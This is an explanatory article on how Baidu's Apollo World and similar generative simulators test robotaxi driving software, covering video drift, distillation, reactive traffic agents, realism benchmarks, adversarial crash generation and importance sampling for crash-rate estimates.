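The contents of a scene can also change even when image quality stays stable. A network that has learned to correct its errors will return to something plausible, but not necessarily to what was there before. A parked white van might turn grey, for example. Such changes are harmless for much of a drive, but they are a fault if AI Driver sees a child step behind the van, goes around the block and finds neither the van nor the child. DreamX-World supports returning to places it has already generated. Other developers build a 3D model from their video as it is generated and use that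 model to guide later frames.

### Distillation and the 1/30-second limit

Wang's limit of 1/30 of a second for each safety decision, which 东方财富网 and Gasgoo both report, is about 33 milliseconds.

At 50 km/h, a car travels 46 centimetres in 1/30 of a second. Braking from that speed takes about 14 metres on a dry road, so one extra cycle makes a modest difference, but a delay of half a second adds seven metres. The limit applies to AI Driver, and what it requires of the simulator depends on whether the time is measured in the simulation or in the real world.

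The world has to advance in steps of 1/30 of a simulated second or less. If it advances only ten times a second, AI Driver makes two out of every three decisions on old images, and the test can't show how the car behaves at its real pace. A slow simulator can meet this requirement by stopping its clock between frames, but a 20-minute trip then takes 36,000 frames instead of the 12,000 needed at 10 frames a second, which triples both the work and the opportunities for drift.

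The time limit for each frame is much harder to meet when the data must be generated in real time. *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews, reports that Apollo World can produce camera and lidar data in real time. Suppose one pass through a diffusion network takes 10 milliseconds and a good picture needs 50 passes. Each frame would then take half a second, which is fifteen times the limit.

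Distillation reduces the number of passes. Engineers use the slow model as a teacher and train a student model to reach a similar result in a few large steps. With three passes, the same hardware would need 30 milliseconds, leaving three milliseconds for the decoder and everything else. QbitAI reports that Baidu used knowledge distillation, along with other methods, to make the virtual world respond to the car in real time, but it doesn't give the speed before or after.

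DreamX-World began as a generator that produces all frames of a clip jointly, which gives good pictures but can't run in a closed loop. Its developers turned it into a model that works forwards in time and needs only a few passes per frame. They used a form of distribution matching distillation, in which a student model's pictures must collectively resemble the teacher's but needn't match them one by one. *Self Forcing*, by Huang and colleagues, used related techniques to generate video with a delay of less than a second on a single graphics processor.

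Distilling a model to make it faster can reduce the variety of its output, because the student may mostly reproduce what the teacher generates most often and leave out the rest. This matters more in a driving test than in a video for entertainment, since the rare version may be the one in which the oncoming car doesn't stop. A developer who distils a simulator should therefore compare how often the teacher and the student generate unusual events, as well as how good their pictures look.

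### The Waymo World Model

The closest published counterpart to Apollo World is the Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February. Waymo started from Genie 3 because it had already learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. According to Waymo, most simulators in the industry learn only from their company's own drives, which limits them to situations the fleet has encountered.

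Those videos contain no lidar. Waymo's further training taught the model to convert what it had learned from flat video into 3D lidar output for Waymo's own sensors. The model generated a point cloud of an elephant, which Waymo's fleet had presumably never scanned. The elephant's shape may well be right, since the model has learned about elephants from video and about lidar from streets. But there is no recording to check it against, a problem that matters more for less common objects.

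Waymo's engineers can change the driving actions to examine whether the car could safely have driven on in a situation where it gave way. They can also control the layout, including the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. The model also converts ordinary dashcam footage into the camera and lidar data that Waymo's car would have recorded. Waymo showed examples from Norway and Death Valley, and considers this the most realistic use because it starts from real events.

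Like other developers, Waymo said that longer simulations are harder to compute and to keep stable, and it built a more efficient variant for them. The examples include a busy neighbourhood and a steep street with motorcyclists. Waymo called the reduction in computing dramatic but didn't give a figure or say how long the runs lasted.

机器之心 argues that Waymo's public examples depend more on engineers to set up the interactions, and that none shows a complete passenger trip. The second point is fair for the demonstrations, but the first is harder to judge. To test usefully whether its car could have driven on, Waymo needs the other driver to respond, and it hasn't explained how that driver decides what to do. The two systems' results can't be compared either, because Baidu hasn't published benchmark scores or independent evaluations, and The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to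 simulate driving scenarios* noted that Waymo hadn't either.

Waymo has said that its model began by learning from general video. Baidu has given a figure of a billion frames for Apollo World but hasn't said whether the model also began that way or learned from driving data alone, which makes the figure hard to interpret.

### Rebuilding a recorded drive

Developers can also produce new images by rebuilding a real street in 3D from a recorded drive. UniSim, which Yang and colleagues presented in 2023, was an influential example. It used the camera and lidar recording of a single drive to build one 3D representation of the fixed background and another of each moving object. Engineers could then remove a car, add one or move one into another lane, and compute what the sensors would record from a new position.

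The calculation follows a line from the camera into the scene. At each point i along the line, the representation supplies a colour c(i) and an opacity α(i) between 0 and 1. The colour of the pixel is

C = Σ w(i)·c(i), with w(i) = α(i)·(1 − α(1))·…·(1 − α(i−1)).

The weight w(i) is the share of light that comes from point i after everything in front of it has blocked some. Applying the same weights to distances instead of colours gives a lidar reading, so the camera and lidar data agree because both come from the same geometry. The program looks up the background again for each frame instead of predicting it, so the background does not drift.

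Later systems replaced the neural representation with 3D Gaussian splats, millions of small, soft-edged blobs that a graphics processor can draw very quickly. Like UniSim, they are limited by the recording, which has no information about places the sensors didn't see. If a parked lorry hid a side street from the recording car, the simulator has no data for that street when the tested car pulls out past the lorry. UniSim used a network to fill in such gaps, which works for small ones. Waymo says that purely reconstructive methods, including Gaussian splats, break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the original, and that its generative model stays realistic and consistent on such routes.

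Waymo has an interest in that comparison, but the geometry supports its claim. A generator can always produce a side street, but it may not match the real one. Reconstruction is therefore better for testing whether the car would have braked in time at a junction where it nearly hit someone, provided it stays close to its original path. A generator is better for exploring what would have happened if the car had taken the other exit. The two can also work in sequence. In one of Waymo's demonstrations, the simulation follows a real event, then switches smoothly to generated camera and lidar images as another car drives the wrong way towards Waymo's.

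### New surroundings on the same road

A reconstruction keeps the light and weather of the day the car recorded the scene, including shadows and puddles, but a generator can change them. According to 机器之心, Apollo World can show a stretch of road in a rainforest, desert, tunnel or snowy forest, on a coast, or under the northern lights. The road itself stays largely the same, while the scenery, light, weather and sensor data change. Waymo offers six times of day, from dawn to night, and five kinds of weather.

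Keeping the road fixed makes it easier to isolate the effect of weather. If AI Driver handles a junction in sunshine but fails there in fog, the fog is the likely cause. The comparison is most reliable in the first few seconds, because once the car brakes a little earlier in the fog, reactive traffic will respond and the two runs will differ in more than the weather.

A simulation of snow must also change how the car brakes, as well as the picture. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car needs about 14 metres to brake from 50 km/h. On snow, with a coefficient of 0.2, it needs about 49. If the generator makes the road white but the simulated car still stops in 14 metres, AI Driver can pass the snow test by driving as it would on a dry road. 机器之心 gives longer braking distances in rain as an example of the physical accuracy that Baidu's criteria require, but doesn't report that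 the snowy forest has slippery roads. The lidar data would also have to change, since falling snow reflects some of the laser pulses back early, and the other drivers would have to slow down.

Desert and snow scenes are useful to Baidu because Apollo Go carries passengers in Dubai and is testing or expanding in Switzerland. The northern lights are mostly for demonstration. Apollo Go's work in Hong Kong and London requires more than new scenery, because traffic there keeps to the left. A car can't learn to give way to the right at a roundabout from changes of scenery on a fixed road.

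## Simulated road users that react to the car

Apollo World simulates other road users as agents (virtual drivers, cyclists and pedestrians), which is why Baidu calls it "agent-driven". According to QbitAI, each agent has a goal and its own way of behaving, and it adjusts its decisions to what the others do. 机器之心 adds that Apollo World models the agents jointly with the car being tested.

Baidu hasn't said what form a goal takes. In *MixSim* (Suo, 2023), the goal is a route through the road network, such as leaving by an off-ramp. A learned policy (a rule for choosing the next action) handles everything else, such as braking to avoid a collision. Engineers can therefore give a virtual car a new route without scripting how it drives.

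### The ramp example

In one of Baidu's demonstrations, the robotaxi is approaching the ramp to an elevated road while a car on a side road is about to merge. If the robotaxi takes the ramp, the other car has enough space and merges. If the robotaxi stays on the surface road, it fills that space, so the other car slows down, stops and waits. In a replay, the other car would do the same thing whichever road the robotaxi took.

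On a real road, the side-road driver has to guess the robotaxi's route from its position, speed and indicator, and sometimes guesses wrong. A model that handles all the cars jointly could accidentally remove these mistakes if information about the robotaxi's planned route leaks into its prediction of the side-road car. That car would then stop for a robotaxi that had given no sign of staying on the surface road, and the test would leave out crashes caused by misunderstanding.

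Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, set a rule against this for Waymo's public competition in simulating traffic. Let r(t) be the tested car's position and motion at step t, and x(t), as before, everything else on the road. The model must split into two factors,

p( r(t+1), x(t+1) | past ) = p( r(t+1) | past ) · p( x(t+1) | past ),

where "past" covers everything up to step t. The other road users can respond to what the car has done, but not to what it is about to do. Engineers can also replace the factor for r with any driving software, which they need to do if the simulator is to test new versions.

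Baidu hasn't said whether Apollo World follows such a rule. Engineers could check by running the ramp scene twice with the same random numbers, once for each destination. The side-road car should behave the same way in both runs until the robotaxi visibly does something different.

The demonstration also shows only one response to each choice the robotaxi makes. Some real drivers would speed up and squeeze in ahead of it. 机器之心 writes that the side-road car "may" stop and wait, and how fair the test is depends on how often it does.

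### Traffic density and driving style

Engineers can set Apollo World's traffic to sparse, moderate or dense, and can make the other drivers more cautious or more aggressive. QbitAI reports that if AI Driver makes a mistake, they can restart the scene from the same initial conditions and change only how the surrounding cars behave. That would show, for example, whether AI Driver merges safely only when other drivers are patient.

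Adding cars is easier than making them behave as they would in dense traffic, where people drive more slowly, leave shorter gaps and push their way in. If the density control only adds cars that drive as they would on an empty road, the result won't resemble a real rush hour.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) describes a single network that can drive aggressively, normally or cautiously. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward that depended on ten adjustable weights. Each virtual driver received random weights at the start of a run, and the network took those weights as an input, so it learned to drive under many combinations. After training, the researchers fixed the weights to produce each style.

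The aggressive drivers crashed most often and also reached their destinations most often. The cautious drivers crashed slightly more often than the normal ones, which the researchers attribute to hesitation in dense traffic. Moving the control from aggressive toward cautious therefore doesn't always reduce crashes.

*ECoSim* (2026) describes finer control that lets engineers steer individual agents with a sketch, a text instruction or a latent code (a list of numbers that summarises a behaviour). To create new situations, it applies one agent's behaviour to another agent in a similar setting. Baidu hasn't explained how its own controls work or which control settings match the drivers of any particular city.

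### Learning from recorded traffic

Many published agents learn by imitation. A network receives the map and the recent movements of everyone in the scene, and learns to predict what each road user did next. It has to predict a range of possible actions, because the average of several sensible actions can be a bad one. For example, if half the recorded drivers passed a stopped van on the left and half on the right, a car following the average path would hit the van.

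SMART, which won the 2024 round of Waymo's competition, predicts road users' movements much as a language model predicts text. It has a learned list of half-second movements and predicts how likely each agent is to make each one next. The simulator picks one movement per agent according to those probabilities and carries it out, and the network predicts again from the new positions. *Driving is a Game* (2025) used a version with 1,024 movements. At 50 km/h, a car covers about seven metres in half a second, during which a simulated driver can't respond to anything new. Human reactions aren't much faster, so this delay does less harm than a similar one in the robotaxi's own cameras would.

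Imitated driving tends to drift, as frame-by-frame video does. A virtual car that wanders slightly out of its lane is soon in a position from which few recorded drivers had to recover. Most of the gap between the model in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) and the leading systems came from collisions and leaving the road, which is consistent with errors building up over an eight-second run.

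The usual remedy is to train the network further in closed loop, letting it drive on from its own output and teaching it to return to what the recorded drivers did. Montali and colleagues found that the winning team in the 2023 competition was the only one to use closed-loop training. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes SMART-R1, which starts with next-movement prediction and then combines closed-loop training with reinforcement learning.

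*RLFTSim* (2026) uses the competition's realism score as the reward, and can add a second reward when agents reach a chosen goal. This raises the score efficiently, but makes it weaker evidence of realism, because the network has been trained to maximize it.

### How Waymo's competition scores realism

Entrants in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge receive 1.1 seconds of each recorded scene and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, at ten steps a second, for up to 128 road users. The organisers measure how probable the recorded behaviour is among the simulated futures. They don't simply measure how close a simulated path comes to the recording, because it shows only one of the things that could have happened.

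For speed, they pool one car's values from all 80 steps of all 32 futures, which gives 2,560 numbers, and sort them into intervals. If the recorded car was travelling at 9 metres per second at step t, and a tenth of the simulated values fall in the same interval, the likelihood q(t) is 0.1. The score for speed over T steps is

m = exp( (1/T) · Σ log q(t) ).

The 2023 version had nine such measures. Four describe motion (speed, acceleration and their equivalents for turning), three describe interaction (distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and collisions), and two describe position relative to the road (distance to the road edge, and leaving the road). The final score is a weighted average in which collisions and leaving the road count double. The 2025 version also includes running red lights.

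This method rewards variety, since a simulator that produces the same future 32 times scores poorly whenever the real person did something else. Even a perfect copy of the recording scores less than 1, because a car's speed changes over eight seconds, so its values fall into several intervals. In 2023, a perfect copy scored 0.722, the winner scored 0.645, and cars that kept their speed and direction scored 0.287.

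*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* reports that SMART-R1 scored 0.7855 on the 2025 leaderboard, while the paper's own model scored 0.7145. The paper's model lets engineers adjust several aspects of an agent's behaviour separately, which the higher-scoring imitation models don't, so for now more control seems to mean less realism. These scores can't be compared with those from 2023 because the organisers have changed the measures and weights.

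*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared other ways of making agents. Agents that learned only by driving among copies of themselves scored 0.68, and adding some human data raised the score to 0.725. An imitation model with closed-loop fine-tuning scored 0.755 even though it crashed more often, so a high score doesn't guarantee that agents drive competently.

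The differences look small partly because the scale covers a narrow range. On 1,000 busy scenes, under the 2024 rules, Distelzweig and colleagues scored random movement at 0.41 and the recording itself at 0.80. A simple rule-driven model scored 0.67, about two thirds of the way up that range, and SMART scored 0.74, about 85 per cent of the way. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 for SUMO, a long-established simulator with hand-written rules. Learned agents are more realistic than rule-driven ones, but by less than the launch coverage of Apollo World might suggest.

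The score leaves out some of what a robotaxi developer most needs to measure. Entrants control the tested car as well as the traffic, so the competition doesn't check how agents react to unfamiliar driving software. Montali and colleagues suggest adding such a check. Because speeds are pooled over time, a driver who brakes a second late may lose few points on the speed measure. No new road users can appear during a run, so the competition can't include a child stepping out from behind a van.

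In 2023, one of the organisers' baseline systems improved from 0.338 to 0.575 when its agents updated their plans twice a second instead of ten times. Less frequent updates made errors build up more slowly but made the agents slower to react.

The competition needs only positions and headings, so Baidu could enter Apollo World's agents without revealing anything about its camera and lidar generation.

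### Traffic that gives way too easily

The standard rule-driven agent in research is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Its acceleration is

dv/dt = a · [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)² ],

where v is its speed, v₀ its preferred speed, s the gap to the car ahead, s* the gap it wants, a its maximum acceleration, and δ a constant that sets how acceleration tails off near the preferred speed. The formula contains nothing about the next lane. An IDM driver ignores a robotaxi that is edging over, then brakes as soon as it is in front. If the robotaxi leaves half the desired gap, an IDM driver at its preferred speed brakes at 4a, or 6 m/s² for a typical a of 1.5. That is hard braking.

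Montali and colleagues call such agents overly accommodating, and replayed cars far too aggressive. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) warns that passive traffic can hide a planner's weaknesses and distort rankings. For example, PDM, a rule-based planner that cannot change lanes, scored 92 out of 100 on a widely used benchmark with IDM traffic. It scored 24 on 1,000 busy scenes from Distelzweig and colleagues, who used the same kind of traffic but a different scoring method.

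They also tested a driver trained by self-play, in which one network controls every car. It caused almost no crashes among copies of itself, but about ten times as many among IDM drivers. The table gives both drivers' scores out of 100 in different kinds of traffic on the busy scenes.

| Traffic | Realism score | PDM | Self-play driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | 0.80 | 20.6 | 38.8 |
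| IDM | 0.67 | 24.0 | 46.7 |
| SMART | 0.74 | 30.4 | 48.5 |
| Cautious | 0.65 | 16.5 | 44.3 |
| Normal | 0.68 | 29.6 | 54.1 |
| Aggressive | 0.67 | 34.0 | 58.4 |

Surprisingly, both drivers did best in aggressive traffic. The score requires the car to reach its goal as well as avoid crashes, and cautious drivers got in PDM's way. Virtual cars also disappear from this simulator when they reach their destinations, so fast drivers may have cleared the road sooner. Polite traffic can make a driver look either safe or stuck, and a single score doesn't show which has happened.

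Developers can accidentally create overly safe traffic. Some teams in the 2023 competition discarded simulated futures that contained a collision. If the robotaxi causes a crash in three of 32 futures and the simulator discards those three, the robotaxi appears to cause no crashes. Montali and colleagues point out that real traffic includes distracted drivers and that a poor driving system ought to crash into some of them.

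One remedy is to replace the rules with learned agents. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used them for the cars that interact most with the tested car and left the rest on their recorded paths. The learned agents scored 0.987 on a measure of variety, against 0.988 for the recordings and 0.841 for the rule-driven IDM. The tested car collided with other vehicles in 1.45 per cent of cases, compared with 2.33 per cent in IDM traffic. In this test, IDM traffic made the tested car look worse because IDM reacts late in complex situations.

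Another useful check is how often the other vehicles collide with one another, which the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists as a standard measure. Peng and colleagues' agents hit one another in 0.44 per cent of cases, close to the 0.40 per cent in the recordings, while IDM's 0.17 per cent is unrealistically low.

Learned agents still share one set of habits, so a driving system can adapt to those habits too. Distelzweig and colleagues therefore recommend testing against several kinds of traffic. Apollo World's style control would allow this if its settings cover the ways real people drive.

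### Crashes that nobody could avoid

Simulated traffic can also be too hostile to test a car fairly. When developers search deliberately for dangerous cases, they often reward a virtual driver for hitting the tested car, and the easiest way to earn that reward is to cause a crash nobody could avoid. Suppose a car pulls out and stops 20 metres ahead of a robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h. A careful human driver in the robotaxi's place would travel about 10 metres during a 0.75-second reaction time and another 14 while braking. That driver would need about 24 metres to stop and would also crash, so the robotaxi's crash is poor evidence of a fault in its driving software.

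Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, sort such crashes by rerunning each one. They keep the hostile car's movements fixed and replace the tested software with a model of a "careful and competent" driver, a standard from UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. A crash counts against the software only if the model driver avoids it.

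By this test, only 7.3 per cent of the crashes from STRIVE, an earlier generator, counted against the software, as did 44.8 per cent of those from another, SafeSim. Their own system, CARS, reached 88.7 per cent. It starts from a model of ordinary driving and chooses a car already in a plausible position to cause trouble as its attacker. STRIVE's attackers exceeded the physical limits on acceleration, braking or turning in 36 per cent of time steps, compared with 0.04 per cent for CARS.

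The result depends on how a careful driver is defined. The share for CARS was 79.7 per cent with a second reference driver and 97.1 per cent with a third, and only 73.8 per cent of the crashes counted under all three. The main reference driver can brake but not swerve, and the study covered no pedestrians or cyclists. A human standard is also lenient for a robotaxi. In the example above, software that reacts in a tenth of a second would stop in less than 16 metres, but the test would still treat a crash as excusable.

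The share of avoidable crashes also depends on the software under test. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) reports 39.8 per cent for a simulator's built-in autopilot and 84.1 per cent for a learned driver in the same set-up. A developer therefore can't measure a generator's fairness once and use that figure for every later version of the software.

*FREA* (2024) deals with the problem earlier, during generation, by limiting the hostile agents so that the tested car still has a feasible way out. This produced many near misses, and the collisions were much less severe than with unrestricted attackers. Baidu hasn't said whether the aggressive setting in Apollo World has such a limit, or how it separates avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones.

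### Drivers from another city

Hong Kong is the first place where Apollo Go has tested right-hand-drive cars. According to DoNews, Hong Kong's road layouts, driving habits and interactions between road users differ from those on the mainland. The test routes on the airport island include roundabouts and junctions where the car must give way. Engineers could mirror mainland recordings to put the traffic on the left, but the virtual drivers would still drive as people do on the mainland, for example in how small a gap they accept at a roundabout.

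Xiao and colleagues tested CARS in new places without retraining it. The share of crashes that counted against the software fell from 88.7 per cent on city streets to 76.4 per cent on Chinese motorways and 57.5 per cent at German roundabouts. Local driving habits may explain little of the drop, because the type of road changed along with the country. A reference driver that can only brake is also at a disadvantage at a roundabout. A better test of local habits would score the same agents on recordings of similar junctions in two cities.

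The obvious remedy is to train on local recordings, and developers may not need many. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, a little human data made self-play agents more realistic, and adding more made hardly any difference. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) presents a method meant to work without any local examples of human driving. But the realism score compares agents with recorded people, so a developer still needs some local recordings to check whether the agents drive like the locals.

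Baidu is well placed to collect them because Apollo Go has run driverless cars in both left-hand-drive and right-hand-drive markets, according to Sia. Its demonstration included roads near Hong Kong's airport, but Baidu hasn't said whether the virtual drivers there learned from people in Hong Kong or on the mainland.

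## Turning road incidents into tests and whole trips

According to DoNews, Baidu describes a cycle in which its fleet runs into a problem on a real road, Apollo World reproduces and varies the problem, and AI Driver trains and is tested on the results. Baidu then uses the findings to update the cars' software, and the cars return to the road, where they meet new problems.

Gasgoo reports that one of Wang Liang's cases was a pedestrian falling in the car's blind spot. To illustrate each stage, suppose this happens beside a robotaxi waiting at the kerb, and the car starts to pull away before detecting the person.

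### Finding the incident

Sia reports that Apollo World identifies "high-value scenarios" in real driving data, but Baidu hasn't explained how. If the robotaxi braked hard for the pedestrian, searching the logs for hard braking would find the drive. But if it never detected the pedestrian and missed them by luck, the log would look like those of thousands of ordinary departures, and a search for the car's reactions wouldn't find it.

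Developers can also select situations by how unusual they are. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selects 118 test cases from about 56,000 recordings of American drivers, each 15 seconds long. It describes each recording with 48 numbers, such as the car's lowest speed and its distance from the nearest vehicle. The method first picks cases from across the whole range, including rare extremes, then weights them to match the mix of situations in ordinary driving. The test can therefore include a violent cut-in without overstating how often one happens.

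A selection like this depends on what the numbers measure. Qian and colleagues used the car's own motion and radar readings of nearby vehicles, and left out single-vehicle crashes. None of their 48 numbers would identify a person lying beside a parked car. Baidu's cars record camera and lidar data, which could allow a fuller description.

### Rebuilding and rerunning it

An incident in a blind spot is hard to rebuild because the sensors recorded little of what happened there. Earlier frames may show the pedestrian walking beside the car, and later ones may show them getting up. Engineers have to guess where the person lay in between, so it makes sense to rebuild several versions with the person at different distances from the wheels.

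Engineers should first run the old software in the rebuilt scene. If it doesn't repeat its mistake, the scene probably lacks whatever caused it, such as glare on a lens, so a pass by the new software would be weak evidence that the problem is fixed.

When simulated road users vary their behaviour, one clean rerun isn't enough to show that the software has stopped making the mistake. If it still makes the mistake in a tenth of all runs, any single run has a 90 per cent chance of going well. The chance of 29 clean runs in a row would be just under 5 per cent (0.9²⁹), so engineers need that many to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate has fallen below a tenth.

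### Varying it

DoNews writes that Baidu can turn one real event into hundreds or thousands of tests by changing the weather, the traffic and other people's behaviour. For example, six kinds of surroundings, three traffic densities and three driving styles make 54 combinations, and 20 positions for the pedestrian bring the total to 1,080.

Some variations are much more informative than others. In another of Wang's cases, a child runs into the road. Suppose the child comes out from behind a parked van. A car travelling at 36 km/h that reacts in a tenth of a second needs about 8.3 metres to stop on a dry road. If the child appears 4 metres ahead, the car can't stop in time, and at 15 metres it stops easily. Versions between about 6 and 10 metres distinguish good software from bad, because a car that slowed to 30 km/h before reaching the van would need only 5.9 metres. The scene has to begin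 several seconds before the child appears, so that the test includes whether the car slows down.

The 1,080 versions also share one street, one reconstruction and one original mistake, so they provide far less evidence than 1,080 independent tests would. If AI Driver fails in 5 per cent of them, that figure depends on which versions the engineers chose to make and isn't a crash rate for real streets.

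### Searching for danger

Apollo World can also generate situations that the fleet has never encountered, according to Sia. Researchers search for dangerous situations in several ways. In one, called adversarial generation, a program changes the behaviour of other road users, runs the test, and keeps the changes that bring the tested car closer to a crash.

One way to steer such a search away from unavoidable crashes is a penalty for abnormal behaviour. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) uses one based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. In its simplest form, such a search maximises

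danger(q) − λ · KL(q ‖ p),

where p is the distribution of normal traffic behaviour, q is the distribution the search has chosen, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If q makes a driver certain to do something that one driver in a thousand does, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9. For something that one driver in a million does, it is about 13.8. The search will then prefer a driver who brakes late to one who reverses down a motorway, unless the second is much more dangerous.

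In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) draw on real crashes instead. Before a real collision, drivers usually notice the danger and brake, often too late. The attacking vehicles produced by two earlier generators, STRIVE and LD-scene, mostly kept accelerating until they hit the tested car. The researchers' system, CrashSim, takes an ordinary recorded street scene and uses a vision-language model (an AI model that interprets images and text) to find a plausible conflict in it. It then retrieves a similar real crash from a small library and uses that crash's timing to guide a traffic generator. It also keeps the mix of crash types close to US accident statistics.

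The resulting set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes showed the differences between five planners more clearly than ordinary recordings did. It is encouraging for Baidu that a small library of real crashes was enough to guide thousands of generated ones. But the real crashes were between human drivers, and a robotaxi may get into trouble in other ways, such as by stopping where nobody expects it to.

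A search can also start from the collision and work backwards. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) describes COSTER, which finds the riskiest moment of a recorded scene, inserts a vehicle touching the tested car, and generates the traffic that led up to it. This suits incidents like the one in the blind spot, where engineers know the outcome and need a plausible way to reach it. COSTER guarantees a collision only if the tested car follows its expected path. With new software, the car may wait a second longer and avoid the crash, so engineers still have to run the scene forwards in a closed loop.

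### From dangerous tests to a crash rate

All these searches find ways a car can fail, but they don't measure how often it would fail on a real road. Importance sampling does both by making dangerous behaviour more common in the simulator, then giving each crash a smaller weight to correct for this.

Let b be everything the other road users do during one test, p(b) its probability in normal traffic, and q(b) its probability in the altered traffic. Let C(b) be 1 if the tested car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The crash rate in normal traffic is

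Σ p(b)·C(b) = Σ q(b)·C(b)·w(b), with w(b) = p(b)/q(b).

Engineers can therefore run n tests in the altered traffic and estimate the rate as

(1/n) · Σ C(bᵢ)·w(bᵢ).

The estimate is correct on average provided that q gives some probability to every behaviour that could lead to a crash.

Suppose a reckless cut-in happens in one of every 10,000 merges, and the tested software crashes in one of every 50 such cut-ins. The true rate is then two crashes per million merges. In the altered traffic, engineers make the cut-in happen in half of all merges, so each cut-in gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. They run 10,000 merges and get about 5,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. The raw crash rate is 1 per cent, but the weighted estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or two per million. In normal traffic, 10,000 merges would most likely have produced no crashes.

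The same example shows how the method can go wrong. An ordinary merge has a weight of about 2. If the software crashed during one of them, the estimate would rise by 2/10,000, which is a hundred times the true crash rate from cut-ins. If ordinary merges cause crashes too rarely to show up in 5,000 tests, the estimate will usually leave those crashes out. Importance sampling is therefore efficient only if engineers, or a trained network, already have a good idea of which situations are dangerous.

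Long drives make this much harder, because a drive's weight is the product of the ratios for every altered decision. Suppose each altered decision increases the average squared weight by only 1 per cent. If ten cars each make 300 altered decisions, the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.01³⁰⁰⁰, or about nine trillion, and a few tests with enormous weights would determine the estimate. If only ten decisions are altered, the increase is about 10 per cent. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) cites this kind of variance as a reason many methods handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

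In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) therefore made only selected vehicles in their highway simulation behave dangerously, and only at selected moments. This works because most serious crashes involve few vehicles. They cite American figures for 2018, when crashes involving one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5 per cent of motor vehicle crash deaths.

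### The 2023 Nature experiment

Two years later, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained a neural network to choose those moments. At each step, a separate measure of danger identified the vehicle most able to cause a crash and the manoeuvre that would cause it. The network then set the probability of that manoeuvre. Its reward was higher when the resulting crash estimate was less variable, so training did not favour crashes that carried little information.

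Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because uneventful moments, which make up most driving, swamped the useful ones. The researchers removed the uneventful steps from the training data and joined up the critical ones, which is why the method is called "dense". In the basic test, a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, this removed 99.78 per cent of all steps. In a related experiment, where the only aim was to cause as many crashes as possible, the network found combinations of manoeuvres that an engineer might not script. In one, a car cut in and forced the tested car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lanes into the tested car's path.

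The researchers measured testing speed by counting the tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence. In normal traffic with crash rate P, that takes about (1.645/0.3)²/P tests, enough to produce about 30 crashes. The simulated driver crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million drives, so the estimate needed about 190 million drives. In the altered traffic, the driver crashed about 20,000 times as often. The number of tests fell by a smaller factor, about 2,100, because the crashes had unequal weights and the estimate needed roughly 290 of them instead of 30.

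| Test | Tests needed in normal traffic | Tests needed in altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

The last two rows come from a real Lincoln car on test tracks, with virtual traffic fed into its software. The figures for normal traffic in those rows must be calculations, since nobody drove 25 million laps.

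The experiment is strong evidence that developers can search for rare crashes and still estimate how often they happen. However, the estimate is for crashes in the researchers' model of normal traffic, so it can be no more accurate than that model. The researchers varied only the other vehicles and the shape of the road, so the tests left out weather and pedestrians hidden in blind spots.

To use the method, Baidu would need to know the probability of each action it makes more common, both in normal traffic and in the altered traffic. Agents that choose from a list of possible movements, like those in SMART, provide these probabilities directly. Baidu hasn't disclosed whether its agents do, or whether it uses importance sampling. The random variation in the camera and lidar data wouldn't need a weight if engineers left it unchanged.

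### Driving a whole trip

Lucia quotes Yang Ze as saying that Apollo World "focuses more on closed-loop simulation of complete tasks". 可杨 reports that Yang Ze called these tasks virtual orders, which can start and end anywhere in the virtual city. According to 机器之心, AI Driver accepts an order, drives to the pick-up point and takes the passenger to the destination. A real trip like this can last 20 or 30 minutes and cross dozens of junctions.

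QbitAI reports that in Baidu's demonstration, several virtual cars left the same place for different destinations, on Shenzhen's Binhai Avenue and near Hong Kong's airport. 机器之心 describes them as a virtual fleet carrying out road tests in parallel. It isn't clear whether the cars share one simulated city or each have a copy. If they share one, they could get in one another's way, as real robotaxis might when several wait for passengers at the same airport kerb.

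Long trips demand far more reliability than single junctions. If a car handles each junction correctly with probability s, and the junctions are independent, it completes a trip with n junctions with probability

sⁿ.

With s = 0.999 and n = 40, this is about 0.96. A car that fails at one junction in 1,000 therefore fails on about one trip in 25. The failure may be a missed turn or a blocked lane rather than a crash, but the passenger will notice it. To complete 99 per cent of its trips, the car could fail at only about one junction in 4,000.

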